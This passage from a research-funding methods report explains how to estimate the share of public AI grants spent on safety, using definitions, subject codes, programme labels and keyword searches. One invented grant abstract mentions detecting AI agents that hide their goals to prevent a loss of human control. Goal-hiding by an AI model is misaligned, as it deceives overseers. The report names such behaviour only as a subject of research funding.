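The change from 2% to 2.8% is not reliable evidence of a trend. The US share fell from 30% in the older data to 21% in the newer data, and the number of US articles fell from about 13,500 to 11,829 even though the worldwide total rose. Replacing 2018 with 2024 can't plausibly explain these drops. ETO improved its records of authors' affiliations between the two editions, and other changes to its data may also have affected the totals.

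All these figures count English-language papers rather than spending. They leave out articles published only in Chinese, and a cheap theoretical paper counts as much as an experiment that cost millions. They also include research that companies paid for. Microsoft's researchers, for example, contributed to 326 of the safety articles in the newest data. An analyst can use ETO's definition to sort grants, but the 2% figure does not estimate the safety share of public funding.

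### The same words in policy and research

Governments usually describe their aims in terms of trustworthy AI, and researchers use much of the same vocabulary. Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024) compared the two in a paper for FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. (The paper is separate from the FAS analysis, which has the same main title, *Trust Issues*.) They read ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the UK and the US, and searched 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for words based on NIST's list, such as "safety", "bias" and "reliability". At least one of these words appeared in the title or abstract of 322,209 papers.

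Six terms appear consistently in the policy documents: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The governments mostly agree on what these mean. However, Canada's documents treat fairness as a matter of procedure, including an impartial decision-maker and a right to be heard, while those of the other four countries emphasise discrimination. Only the US documents connect privacy with intellectual property.

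Researchers had different priorities. In 2021, 14,812 papers mentioned reliability and only 276 mentioned accountability. To see what researchers meant, Toney-Wails and colleagues read the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each word:

| Word | How the 50 papers used it |
|---|---|
| Safety | About half meant the safety of AI; the rest used AI to make something else safer, such as construction or medicine |
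| Bias | Nearly two-thirds used it in a technical sense, such as the "weights and biases" inside a neural network |
| Security | Most applied AI to security problems; eight mentioned it only in passing, as in "food security" |
| Reliability | Over half meant the reliability of AI; about a third used AI to make something else more reliable |
| Privacy | The vast majority were about protecting the privacy of data |

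Differences in how governments and researchers use terms are more serious for someone counting grants than for someone negotiating international standards. A search term that has the intended meaning in only half the grants it matches can double the total. Toney-Wails and colleagues conclude that governments and researchers broadly agree and that the remaining differences are manageable, which may be right for negotiators.

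*Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco 2023) calculates that the 322,209 papers make up 14% of AI research, seven times ETO's 2%. The two figures cover different periods, and the keyword list includes privacy, which ETO mostly leaves out. But many of the extra papers are probably irrelevant to AI safety. The table above can't be used to correct the 14%, because highly cited papers aren't a random sample.

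Toney and Probasco got more relevant results by looking for groups of papers connected by citations. They found 18 groups in which at least a quarter of the papers used one of the words. The central papers in every group were relevant, including some with none of the words in their titles. Grant records don't cite one another, so an analyst can't copy this method directly. A definition for grants should describe what the researchers will do, because a word like "trustworthy" is weak evidence that a project is safety research.

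### Can safety be separated from capability?

A more basic objection is that no definition can work because safety and capability research are the same, or nearly so. If every safety grant also pays for capability research, the safety share of spending doesn't measure anything distinct.

Ren, Basart and colleagues tested part of this claim in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected 26 chat models' scores on standard capability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. They combined these into a single capability score for each model using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores on which the models differ most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings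 are identical, 0 means that they are unrelated, and a negative number means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| What the test is meant to measure | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, for research on supervising very capable AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of ordinary ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
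| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the first four safety tests in the table look much like additional capability tests. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety tests they examined mostly track general capability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a capability improvement as progress on safety, and they warn that researchers have a reason to do this in grant applications if funders favour safety.

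These results support only a weaker form of the objection. Scores on around half of the tests do not correlate closely with capability, and more capable models do worse on some of them. A funder who paid only for capability research could not expect models to become less sycophantic or harder to misuse.

The correlations are also calculated across different models, whereas many safety projects try to improve a given model. For example, the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, had a correlation of 0.96 with plain accuracy across language models. Ren and colleagues accept that it may still isolate the quality of confidence estimates when researchers compare several techniques on a single model. A project can therefore do distinct safety work even if the usual test for its topic correlates with capability.

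For anyone sorting grants, the most worrying finding is that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which tests would track capability, because an analyst reading abstracts has little else to go on. It makes sense to ask whether each project would still be needed if models simply became larger and more capable, and to mark the doubtful grants so that readers can see how much money they involve.

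Later evidence also suggests that safety and capability are at least partly separate. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to take dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how much such results depend on the choice of score. They ran tests of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) on up to 22 models. In one test, models had to judge whether records of agents' actions were unsafe. Scores on a general knowledge test correlated at 0.71 with overall accuracy on this task, but at only 0.16 with accuracy on harmless records. Small samples were also misleading. Two safety scores appeared to trade off strongly across seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but not across 18 (0.02). With 26 models, Ren and colleagues' highest correlations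 are unlikely to be due to chance, but those around 0.3 could be.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 tests and finds that capability tests with the same label ranked models in similar orders, but safety tests with the same label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often did not. The safety tests may still be good, because a concept such as bias may have several parts. A single total for safety spending can therefore hide large differences in what a government is paying for, so analysts should also publish totals by topic.

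### Six abstracts under four definitions

The following six invented grants are worth $3 million in total. All of them are AI grants, so the denominator stays the same.

| Abstract | Amount | ETO | FAS's clusters | Frontier | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "We will detect advanced AI agents that hide their goals, to prevent a loss of human control." | $200,000 | In | In | In | In |
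| B. "We will stop users from tricking chatbots into answering harmful requests." | $400,000 | In | In | In | Out |
| C. "We will reduce racial bias in software that screens job applicants." | $300,000 | In | In | Out | Out |
| D. "We will let hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient records." | $600,000 | Out | In | Out | Out |
| E. "We will design screens that help doctors notice an AI system's mistakes." | $500,000 | In | Out | Out | Out |
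| F. "We will train language models with half the computing power." | $1,000,000 | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| **Safety total** | | **$1.4m** | **$1.5m** | **$0.6m** | **$0.2m** |
| **Safety share** | | **47%** | **50%** | **20%** | **7%** |

The highest share is more than seven times the lowest. The shares for ETO and FAS's clusters are nearly equal by coincidence. ETO's definition includes the human-computer interaction grant and leaves out the privacy grant, while FAS's clusters do the opposite. The two definitions classify $1.1 million of the $3 million differently, so similar totals don't show that analysts are counting the same research.

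Small changes in wording matter most under the catastrophic-risk definition. If abstract B said "requests for help with biological weapons" instead of "harmful requests", the grant would count and the share under that definition would rise from 7% to 20%, while the other three shares would stay the same. Some classifications are also debatable. If the screens in abstract E explained the AI system's reasoning, an analyst could classify the grant as interpretability, which would raise the share for FAS's clusters to 67%.

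### Reporting a narrow and a broad figure

Because none of these definitions is the correct one, an analyst should report both a narrow and a broad safety share, with the same denominator. The frontier definition is a good basis for the narrow figure. The catastrophic-risk definition is closer to what some readers care about most, but public abstracts often don't mention catastrophes even when the research is relevant to them. The catastrophic-risk total therefore works better as a separate line within the narrow figure.

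ETO's definition is a good basis for the broad figure, with privacy reported separately because definitions treat it so differently. For the six grants, this would give a narrow share of 20% and a broad share of 47%, with another 20% for privacy.

The broad figure should contain everything in the narrow one. ETO's definition doesn't guarantee this, since it leaves out much of the policy research that the frontier definition includes. The simplest solution is to add the missing grants to the broad total and say so. The difference between the two figures then consists entirely of research that only some people count as safety.

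The easiest method is to label each grant by topic, such as alignment, robustness or fairness, and calculate both figures from the labels. Readers who prefer another definition can then work out the share themselves. The analyst should write down the definitions before sorting the grants, because an analyst who has seen the results may be tempted to move the boundary to get a more striking figure.

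The broad figure is the better one to compare with Bengio and colleagues' one-third target, which rests on a similarly broad definition of safety.

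## Using the databases' own subject codes and programme labels

None of the major national systems has a grant category for AI safety alone. China comes closest, with a code that combines AI safety with intelligent systems in general. Elsewhere, analysts have to choose between broad codes for AI and narrow codes for related topics, such as fairness in computing.

### The closest codes in seven systems

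| System | Closest code | Level | Who assigns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields of Research (Australia and New Zealand) | 461101 Adversarial machine learning; 460805 Fairness, accountability, transparency, trust and ethics of computer systems | Six digits, the most detailed | Applicant |
| NSFC application codes (China) | F0608 Intelligent systems and AI safety | Second level, under F06 Artificial intelligence | Applicant |
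| EuroSciVoc (EU) | Artificial intelligence; machine learning | Third and fourth levels | Software |
| Research topics (UK) | Artificial intelligence | Topic, below a broad subject | Applicant or research council |
| NIH spending categories (US) | Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence | One list of overlapping categories | Software |
| KAKENHI review sections (Japan) | 61030 Intelligent informatics | Basic section, the most detailed | Applicant |
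| Canadian Research and Development Classification | Artificial intelligence | Below computer and information sciences | Applicant |

In five of the seven systems, the closest category to AI safety is a general code for AI, so a grant for preventing loss of control over AI agents would normally get the same code as a grant for making the agents faster.

China's F0608 is the exception, but its name is broad. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the code also fits research on protecting AI systems from hackers. "Intelligent systems" could include almost any robot or automated factory. An analyst would have to read a sample of the grants to estimate how much of the money goes to safety.

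The last column of the table matters because applicants and software make different mistakes. In China and Japan, the applicant's choice of code helps determine who reviews the proposal. A researcher working on alignment might choose a machine learning code to get reviewers who understand the methods, even if another code describes the aim better. Bian, Zhu and colleagues, who include NSFC staff, analysed problems with how applicants chose codes and research directions in NSFC's 2018 electronics competition, which drew 4,680 applications in three main schemes. Their analysis doesn't cover AI, but AI applicants choose codes in the same way.

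Software applies its rules more consistently but depends on how each project is described. CORDIS uses text analysis to place projects in EuroSciVoc, the EU's list of scientific fields, and NIH uses it to sort projects into spending categories. The software may miss a project that relies on machine learning if the abstract doesn't mention it. NIH can also put one project in several categories, so adding up the category totals counts some money more than once.

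### Where safety grants end up

The Australian and New Zealand list is the most detailed of the seven for computing. The Australian Research Data Commons (ARDC) describes it as a widely used classification for measuring research in the two countries. The current edition, from 2020, has two-digit divisions, four-digit groups and six-digit fields. Avondale University's *Fields of Research summary* (2024) reproduces all three levels. Division 46 covers information and computing sciences.

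No field in that division has AI safety in its name, so safety grants end up in many places:

| Research topic | Most likely field | What else belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 461199 Machine learning not elsewhere classified | Any machine learning that fits none of the six named fields |
| Robustness to hostile inputs | 461101 Adversarial machine learning | Adversarial methods with other purposes |
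| Fairness and transparency | 460805 Fairness, accountability, transparency, trust and ethics of computer systems | Computer systems without AI, such as voting software |
| Verifying that a system is safe | 461208 Software testing, verification and validation | Ordinary software |
| Human oversight | 460808 Mixed initiative and human-in-the-loop | Interfaces designed for speed or convenience |
| Privacy | 460402 Data and information privacy | Databases and websites |

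Alignment fits the subject codes worst, because its most likely field is a leftover category shared with other topics that have no specific code in the 2020 list.

Many projects also cover several of these topics at once. Deakin Applied Artificial Intelligence Initiative's *Unlocking trust in AI* (2025) describes a project, funded by the Australian Research Council, that dealt with algorithmic bias, security threats, fair decision-making, and ways to explain and assure the behaviour of AI. No field in the table would suit the whole project, though at least three would suit part of it.

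Australian applicants can divide a project between codes by percentage, which makes the counting rule important. Suppose an applicant describes a $500,000 project as 60% deep learning, 30% adversarial machine learning and 10% fairness and ethics. An analyst who treats the last two codes as safety could count three different amounts:

- $200,000, by taking 40% of the grant
- $500,000, by counting any grant that has a safety code
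- nothing, by using only the largest code

The first method is usually best for totals because it counts no money twice. But the percentages are the applicant's rough guesses about subject matter, not a breakdown of the budget. An analyst who assigns every grant a primary focus should avoid mixing percentage totals with totals for whole grants.

The denominator has a similar problem, because AI is spread over several groups. Natural language processing and planning are in group 4602, Artificial intelligence. Deep learning, neural networks and reinforcement learning are in group 4611, Machine learning. Computer vision is in group 4603. A total for 4602 alone would leave out much of modern AI, including the methods behind most large language models. Some relevant research is outside the computing division. For example, Māori natural language processing is under Indigenous studies, as field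 451211.

China's AI code, F06, also leaves out some research that applies AI to other fields. For example, NSFC's 2024 guide puts code H1824, "Big data and artificial intelligence", in its oncology section. An analyst would need to add codes like this one to F06 to include application research in the total for AI grants. One advantage of the separate codes is that an analyst can leave out the application codes to count only research on AI itself.

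### What "adversarial machine learning" includes

Field 461101, adversarial machine learning, looks like the safest Australian field to count because adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters to fool a model, are a standard topic in robustness research. However, the field may also include work on generative adversarial networks, where "adversarial" means that two networks are trained against each other.

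The University of Southern Queensland's *461101. Adversarial machine learning* lists six recent publications that the university files under that code, and none of their titles mentions an attack. Four are about recognising or transmitting emotion in speech, one is a thesis on learning from audio data, and one is about finding informative tweets during a pandemic.

Only one title contains the word "adversarial", in the phrase "adversarial domain adaptation". Domain adaptation means getting a model trained on one kind of data to work on another, such as recordings in a different language. In the adversarial version, one part of the model is trained to identify which dataset a recording came from, while another part is trained to represent the recordings so that the first part fails. This removes features peculiar to one dataset and keeps those common to both, so the model is better at recognising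 emotion in the second language. "Adversarial" here refers to the opposing goals of the two parts during training and does not involve an attacker.

Some analysts might still count the paper as safety research, because ETO's definition includes robustness to unfamiliar data, and a new language is unfamiliar data. But the paper's main aim is to recognise emotions more accurately, so most would call it capability research.

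The Queensland list shows that the code can be badly misleading, but not how often. It covers publications rather than grants, and four of the six list Siddique Latif as an author. To estimate the code's precision, an analyst would need to read a random sample of grants from many universities.

### What four digits leave out

Some databases don't keep the detailed codes. Dimensions, the aggregator that CSET used for its study of US grants, applies the Australian and New Zealand list to grants worldwide, but only down to the four-digit groups. Field 461101 becomes part of 4611, Machine learning, where its grants are mixed with those for deep learning and reinforcement learning. Field 460805 becomes part of 4608, Human-centred computing, which also covers computing education, accessibility and social robotics.

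Safety research can't be identified at the four-digit level. If group 4611 contained $100 million of grants, including $4 million for adversarial machine learning, a user of the four-digit data would see only the $100 million. The four-digit groups can still help to estimate the denominator, total spending on AI research, because 4602, 4603 and 4611 together cover most research on AI itself.

The edition of the list matters too. The category in CSET's study, "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing", comes from the 2008 edition. The 2020 edition splits most of that subject among groups 4602, 4603 and 4611. An analyst who extended CSET's figures using only the new group called "Artificial intelligence" would wrongly find a sharp fall in AI funding.

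### Programme labels

A programme label is not always good evidence of what the funder wanted, because agencies choose programme names for many reasons and some names have little to do with the research.

NSF's Robust Intelligence programme is one of its main programmes for AI in general, but its label is the easiest to misread because it suggests research on robustness. The programme funds research on systems that can perceive, learn, reason, communicate and act, including machine learning, computer vision, language and robotics. "Robust" here means flexible enough to cope with complex surroundings. Some of the grants are for safety research, but you can't identify them from the label.

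Misclassifying one large programme can badly distort an estimate. Suppose an agency spends $500 million on AI grants, of which $25 million (5%) goes to safety. Of that $25 million, $5 million comes from a $100 million general AI programme with "robust" in its name. An analyst who counts the whole programme as safety wrongly adds the other $95 million, which raises the safety total to $120 million and the share to 24%.

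A narrower label, such as NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, is much more precise because the programme accepts only safety projects. But the label misses every safety grant that NSF makes through general programmes such as Robust Intelligence.

#### China's plan for explainable and generalisable AI

An analyst could avoid the mistake with Robust Intelligence by reading the programme's description, but that isn't always enough. NSFC has a major research plan for "explainable and generalizable next-generation" AI, in CSET's translation of one of its calls. The plan's stated aims are to address poor robustness, poor explainability and heavy dependence on data in deep learning. Robustness and explainability are safety topics under ETO's definition, so the plan looks like a large safety programme.

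The topics that it funds give a different impression. NSFC's 2026 call for the plan, *Explainable and Generalisable Next-Generation AI Methods*, has 11 topics. Six apply AI to science, medicine or engineering:

- modelling physical systems
- scientific imaging
- quantum physics
- the design of stellarators, a type of fusion reactor
- biological components that survive extreme industrial conditions
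- aircraft and space engines

The seventh and last application topic is a large model for diagnosing disease from tissue samples. The other four topics are neural networks that recognise geometric symmetry, a platform for managing training data, the theory of how deep networks learn, and "world models" that predict what will happen in a physical environment.

Several topics have performance targets. Researchers on the theory topic, for instance, have to design a new architecture, train it on at least 30 billion tokens (pieces of text) and show that it outperforms a standard Transformer, the design behind most language models. This is capability research, although understanding why networks learn as they do could also help with safety. The world-model topic comes closest to safety because it includes estimating uncertainty and making safe decisions, but these are parts of a larger project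 to build better models. The 2025 AI call that CSET translated similarly covers work on detecting unfamiliar data, along with research on training large models and on how their performance improves with size.

The 2026 call provides for about five grants of 2 million yuan and about four of 3–5 million yuan, or roughly 22–30 million yuan in total. An analyst going by the plan's name or stated aims would count all of that as safety spending, but would probably count little or none of it after reading the topics.

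The plan's grants may also be hard to find by subject. Applicants have to select T01, which belongs to NSFC's department for interdisciplinary research, and can then add up to five other codes. A search for F06 that checks only the first code would miss these grants.

#### A safety topic inside a general programme

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. In 2024, NSFC's call *Frontier Exploration of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence* invited proposals for a special programme whose name doesn't mention safety. Three of its 12 topics come under the heading "AI governance and safety". They cover:

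- evaluating the risks of AI agents that interact with people and with one another
- making models inherently safe and controllable
- detecting AI-generated content and aligning models with human values, including red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and tests for unfairness

NSFC planned to spend 35 million yuan on 10 to 15 two-year projects. If the money were spread evenly over the topics, the three safety topics would get a quarter, or 8.75 million yuan. The actual amount could be quite different, because NSFC didn't promise equal funding for each topic. With so few projects, one extra safety grant of average size would add 2–3 million yuan to the safety total.

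Even the heading doesn't fully separate AI safety topics from the rest. The topic on controllable models includes watermarks that protect the developer's copyright, which most definitions of AI safety would leave out. One of the topics listed under data science aims to reduce false statements by large models, and another deals with poor robustness.

Applicants had to name their chosen topic at the start of the proposal. That name would be the ideal label because it separates the safety topics from the other nine, but the proposals aren't public, so an analyst would have to match the titles of the funded projects to the topics by hand. The subject codes wouldn't identify the topic, because applicants could use any code under F06 or F02, which covers computer science.

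### Using calls as evidence

A call for proposals usually describes a programme in much more detail than the programme's name does, so reading calls is a sensible way to check a label. It can also reveal programmes whose award records don't mention AI.

Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, collected 40,514 notices of funding opportunity (NOFOs) posted between 2009 and 2024 on Grants.gov, the US government's central website for grants. Federal agencies use these notices to invite grant applications. Bateyko and Levy left out defence and intelligence agencies. They searched the full text for 13 terms, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model", and found 633 notices. They then read the matches and discarded those in which AI was irrelevant to the funding, for example because it was mentioned only in a standard appendix. This left 407 notices (64% of the matches).

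They then sorted the 407 notices by what each had to do with AI:

| Role of AI in the notice | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A subject of research | 124 | 30% |
| A tool suggested for reaching other goals | 109 | 27% |
| Education and professional training | 108 | 27% |
| A main product of the project | 60 | 15% |
| Working with AI businesses | 6 | 1% |

Fewer than half of the 407 notices made AI research or an AI product a main purpose of the grant. One of the others suggested that applicants could use machine learning to identify cases of spina bifida, but the successful applicants might not have used AI at all. Counting every grant that followed from the notices would therefore overstate spending on AI.

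On the other hand, relying on short records would miss a lot. Only 68 of the 407 notices (17%) had an AI term in their Grants.gov summaries. Bateyko and Levy also checked fiscal year 2024 spending records for 55 of the federal programme listings linked to the notices, and found AI terms for 36 of them. They warn that some of the other 19 programmes may have funded no AI.

In one of their examples, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development gave grants to reduce crime in public housing, and some housing officials used the money for cameras with facial recognition. Neither the cameras nor the facial recognition appears in the department's spending records. The funding call wouldn't have helped much either, since the officials found uses for the cameras that the department hadn't planned.

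The study has no category for AI safety, though a few of its 407 notices invite relevant research, such as a 2024 State Department programme on reducing the risks of AI-assisted chemical design. Only nine notices set conditions or judging criteria specifically for AI. In one, the Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" like machine learning for treating water pollution. A condition like this affects how researchers use AI, but it doesn't make a water project AI safety research.

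NSF and NIH, which make most of the US grants in Dimensions, are also missing from the sample, probably because they publish notices on their own websites. Other agencies don't have to upload the full text to Grants.gov, and many provide only a link. The 407 notices are therefore an undercount, and basic research is particularly underrepresented.

A more basic problem with calls is that adding up their maximum awards would give a very poor estimate of what agencies spent. Calls usually give a range or a maximum for each award, and the agency may fund fewer projects than it planned. At most of the agencies in the study, the average maximum for AI-related programmes was between $250,000 and $8 million, but at the Department of Commerce it was $60.3 million because of its large regional technology programmes.

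A call is most useful for interpreting award records that share its programme label. If the call accepts only safety projects, the analyst can provisionally count all of its awards and read a sample to check. If safety is one topic among several, the analyst has to sort the awards individually. This method requires the call to be public and the database to link awards to calls, which the UK's Gateway to Research does not do publicly. NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) announces a round of a major Chinese AI programme that is separate from NSFC, but researchers have to log in to a government system or contact the university to see the full guide.

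### When codes are good enough

Codes work well as a first filter for AI grants, provided the analyst chooses broad ones and accepts some irrelevant results. To test a set of codes, the analyst can take a list of known safety grants from another source and see which codes they have. Suppose an Australian database contains 40 such grants. If only 14 of them are coded 461101 or 460805, those two fields have a recall of 35%. If 34 are anywhere in groups 4602, 4603, 4608 and 4611, the broader selection has a recall of 85%. The six missing grants are probably in fields such as law, philosophy or software engineering, so their codes show where to look for others.

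Codes can also give a useful time series, even when the totals are wrong. If a code captures a constant 30% of the relevant grants, its total will be far too low but will grow at the right rate. *Data and Research Hotspot Analyses* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses NSFC's records for the AI field to compare 2024 with 2018. It reports that the number of applications was 2.06 times as high, the number of grants 1.46 times and the amount of money 1.55 times. These ratios, obtained without reading thousands of abstracts, imply that the success rate fell by about 29% while the average grant grew by about 6%.

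Changes to the subject codes can make a funding series inconsistent over time. Wen, Pan and colleagues (2021), in NSFC's review of its work on information sciences, report that the department changed its application codes in 2020 as a pilot for the foundation. This was midway through the period that Xie and colleagues studied. The change probably matters less for a total covering the whole AI field than for individual codes such as F0608. A series for a single code should either start after the change or include the old codes that correspond to the new one. *Overview of NSFC Project Application and Funding Status* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses five-year trends by application code and is a good starting point.

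The way applicants choose codes can change even when the list of codes doesn't. Suppose the number of safety grants doubles from 100 to 200 while the share of applicants who choose a particular code rises from 30% to 45%, perhaps because the topic has become fashionable. The number of grants with that code rises from 30 to 90, so funding appears to triple. The only reliable way to notice this is to read a sample of grants from the first and last years, including grants with other codes.

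Subject codes aren't good enough to measure the safety share or compare countries. A Chinese total based on F0608 would include intelligent systems of every kind. An Australian total based on 461101 and 460805 would include speech recognition and the ethics of all computing but leave out most alignment research. The ratio between the two totals would depend more on how officials drew up the code lists than on what the governments funded.

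## Finding the AI grants with keywords

Codes and labels miss many AI grants, so an analyst usually also has to search the text of the records. A keyword search selects every grant whose title or abstract contains terms from a list, and its accuracy depends mostly on how the list was made.

The most useful model is a study for the OECD, *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects* (2021). Yamashita, Murakami and colleagues built a list of AI terms and used it to search 13 funding streams from eight countries and the European Union. It was the first trial of Fundstat, an OECD project that analyses government research funding one award at a time. The streams include NSF, NIH, CORDIS, KAKEN and both the research council and Innovate UK parts of Gateway to Research. They exclude US defence agencies, although the Navy alone awarded more AI grants than NIH in CSET's data.

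### How the OECD built its list

Yamashita and colleagues began by combining two lists of AI terms. One came from NIH's Medical Subject Headings, a hierarchy of keywords, and the other from an earlier research paper.

To find more terms, they used word2vec, a program that reads a large amount of text and turns each term into a vector, or list of numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Terms that people use in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

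$$\text{similarity}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Real vectors often have hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose "machine learning" is (0.9, 0.4), "random forest", which is a machine learning method, is (0.8, 0.5), and "rainforest" is (0.1, 0.9). The similarity to "machine learning" is 0.99 for "random forest" and 0.50 for "rainforest", so only "random forest" would be a good candidate for the list.

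The OECD team first looked for candidate keywords in AI journals and removed those that were too ambiguous. They then did the same with the text of the grant databases. The second round is worth the effort because applicants and agencies describe research differently from journal authors, so a list taken only from journals could miss common grant terms.

Someone has to remove unsuitable keywords by hand, because word2vec finds terms that appear in similar contexts, whether or not they refer to AI. When Nesta, a British innovation foundation, used word2vec to find terms similar to AI, the results included "convolutional_neural" and "optimization_algorithm". The first is part of the name of a type of neural network and would make a good search term. The second would also match grants for scheduling trains or designing bridges.

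### One core term or two non-core terms

The last step was to divide the list into core and non-core terms. Core terms, such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", refer unambiguously to AI. Non-core terms have other meanings too. "Neural network", for example, can mean a computer model or a group of cells in a brain. Yamashita and colleagues counted a project as AI-related if its abstract contained at least one core term or at least two non-core terms.

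Requiring two ambiguous, non-core terms instead of one reduces false matches. Suppose a database has 9,000 grants unrelated to AI, and each of two such terms appears in 2% of them, or 180 grants. A rule that accepted either term alone would wrongly select up to 360 grants. If the terms appeared independently, only 0.04% of the grants, or about four, would contain both.

In practice, ambiguous terms often appear together. "Neural network" and "pattern recognition" are both common in neuroscience, so a brain study that contains one is more likely to contain the other. If a third of the 180 grants with "neural network" also had "pattern recognition", the rule would wrongly select 60 grants instead of four. An analyst can catch most of these errors by reading the grants that have no core term, which should be a small share of the results.

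### Four abstracts

The next table applies the rule to four invented grants. For simplicity, the core terms are "machine learning" and "computer vision", and the non-core terms are "neural network" and "pattern recognition".

| Abstract | Amount | Core terms | Non-core terms | Selected as AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "We will use computer vision to count fish in underwater videos." | $500,000 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
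| B. "We will study pattern recognition by a neural network when an attacker alters the image." | $300,000 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| C. "We will record how a neural network in the mouse brain stores memories." | $400,000 | 0 | 1 | No |
| D. "We will prove when an agent that is unsure of a person's preferences will let that person correct it." | $200,000 | 0 | 0 | No |

The rule classifies the first three grants correctly, including the brain study. It misses grant D, which is for alignment theory, because the abstract mentions only agents and preferences. B and D are both safety grants, so the true safety share is $500,000 out of $1 million, or 50%. Leaving out D lowers the measured share to $300,000 out of $800,000, or 37.5%. Sorting the selected grants more carefully afterwards won't correct this error, because D isn't among them.

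Wrongly including grants that aren't about AI also lowers the safety share. If abstract C described the mouse's neural network as performing "pattern recognition", the rule would select it too. Unless the analyst noticed the mistake, the safety share would fall to $300,000 out of $1.2 million, or 25%.

Most real alignment abstracts probably mention AI somewhere, but the risk is greater for very mathematical projects and for records without an abstract.

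As with gaps in coverage, missed grants change the safety share only if the search misses a different fraction of the safety grants than of the other AI grants. If *s* is the true share, *r*<sub>s</sub> is the search's recall for safety grants and *r*<sub>o</sub> is its recall for other AI grants, then

$$\text{measured share}=\frac{s\,r_s}{s\,r_s+(1-s)\,r_o}$$

If safety grants account for 5% of AI grant spending and a keyword search finds 60% of both the safety grants and the other AI grants, the measured share is still 5%. If the search finds 60% of the safety grants but 90% of the others, the measured share falls to 3.4%, even though the search finds more AI grants overall. These figures assume that the search selects no irrelevant grants, that the analyst correctly sorts the grants it finds, and that the grants are of similar value.

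### What the OECD found

The results are now mostly of historical interest. According to the OECD, AI funding in the 13 streams rose from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. Part of this roughly 17-fold increase is due to some streams lacking data for some years. Funding in the nine streams with complete data for 2008 to 2018 rose from $525 million to $2.2 billion, or about 15% a year. Science|Business' *EU, NIH, NSF are the world’s largest public funders of artificial intelligence* (2021) notes that the amounts aren't adjusted for inflation, so real growth was slower.

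Funding fell in 2006–07, when the EU cut its spending, and again in 2014, when NIH's AI funding fell. EU funding doubled in 2019, so a comparison that ended in 2018 would make EU funding look much smaller.

The US think tank ITIF (2021) reports that the combined AI funding of NIH and NSF grew from $100 million in 2001 to $1.6 billion in 2019. This was a little under half of the total for the 13 streams in both years. The OECD reports that the same two agencies provided over three-quarters of the money for the whole period, so their share must have been much higher in the years between. At NSF, AI's share of research funding rose from 1.1% to 14.5%. The UK research councils, Innovate UK and the Dutch Research Council also spent between 10% and 15% of their research money on AI in 2019.

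Yamashita and colleagues then looked at what kinds of AI research the agencies were funding. They used Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a statistical method that looks for groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents. Each group is a "topic", and the method treats each document as a mixture of topics. They ran it separately for each agency, compared the results by hand and ended up with 21 topics in five themes:

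- general AI techniques, such as machine learning
- AI prerequisites and impact, such as education, training and social impact
- fields of AI, such as computer vision and language processing
- medical applications
- other applications, such as business and social science

In six of the 13 streams, the most common AI projects were about particular techniques or fields of AI. The others mainly funded applications.

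Safety is not among the five themes or the OECD's example topics. The closest example is social impact, which could include research on jobs or public attitudes as easily as research on harm. The published themes therefore help with the denominator of the safety share but not the numerator.

Topic modelling is not a promising way to find safety grants. A grant for protecting image classifiers from attack shares most of its vocabulary with other computer vision grants, so a topic model would probably group it with them. Safety grants are also a small minority, and if a model has only a few topics per agency, those topics will tend to represent larger groups of grants.

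### Running the search inside the agencies

Some agencies don't publish the records needed for this kind of study. The OECD's solution is to write the code and let the agency run it on its own database. The agency then sends back results, such as the number of projects that contain the keywords, without sharing the confidential text. The OECD had already used this arrangement for confidential business data in the microBeRD project.

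The same design could help measure safety spending. For example, UKRI could search abstracts that it withholds from Gateway to Research, and NSF could search full proposals instead of the short public abstracts.

When an agency reports only the number of matching grants, outsiders can't read the grants to check whether they are relevant. If a health agency reported 900 matches for "alignment", outsiders couldn't tell that most were about aligning DNA sequences. It would help to test the terms on a public database first, then ask the agency's staff to read a random sample of the matches and report how many were relevant. The OECD can also rely on its relationships with member governments, but an independent analyst usually can't rely on such relationships.

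Fundstat has since become a standing collection of award records. The OECD still describes it as experimental and intends it to complement official statistics, which come mainly from surveys. Researchers have also used methods other than keyword lists. In *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals*, Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues (2025) applied a trained classifier to Fundstat's project descriptions.

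### How the search changes the denominator

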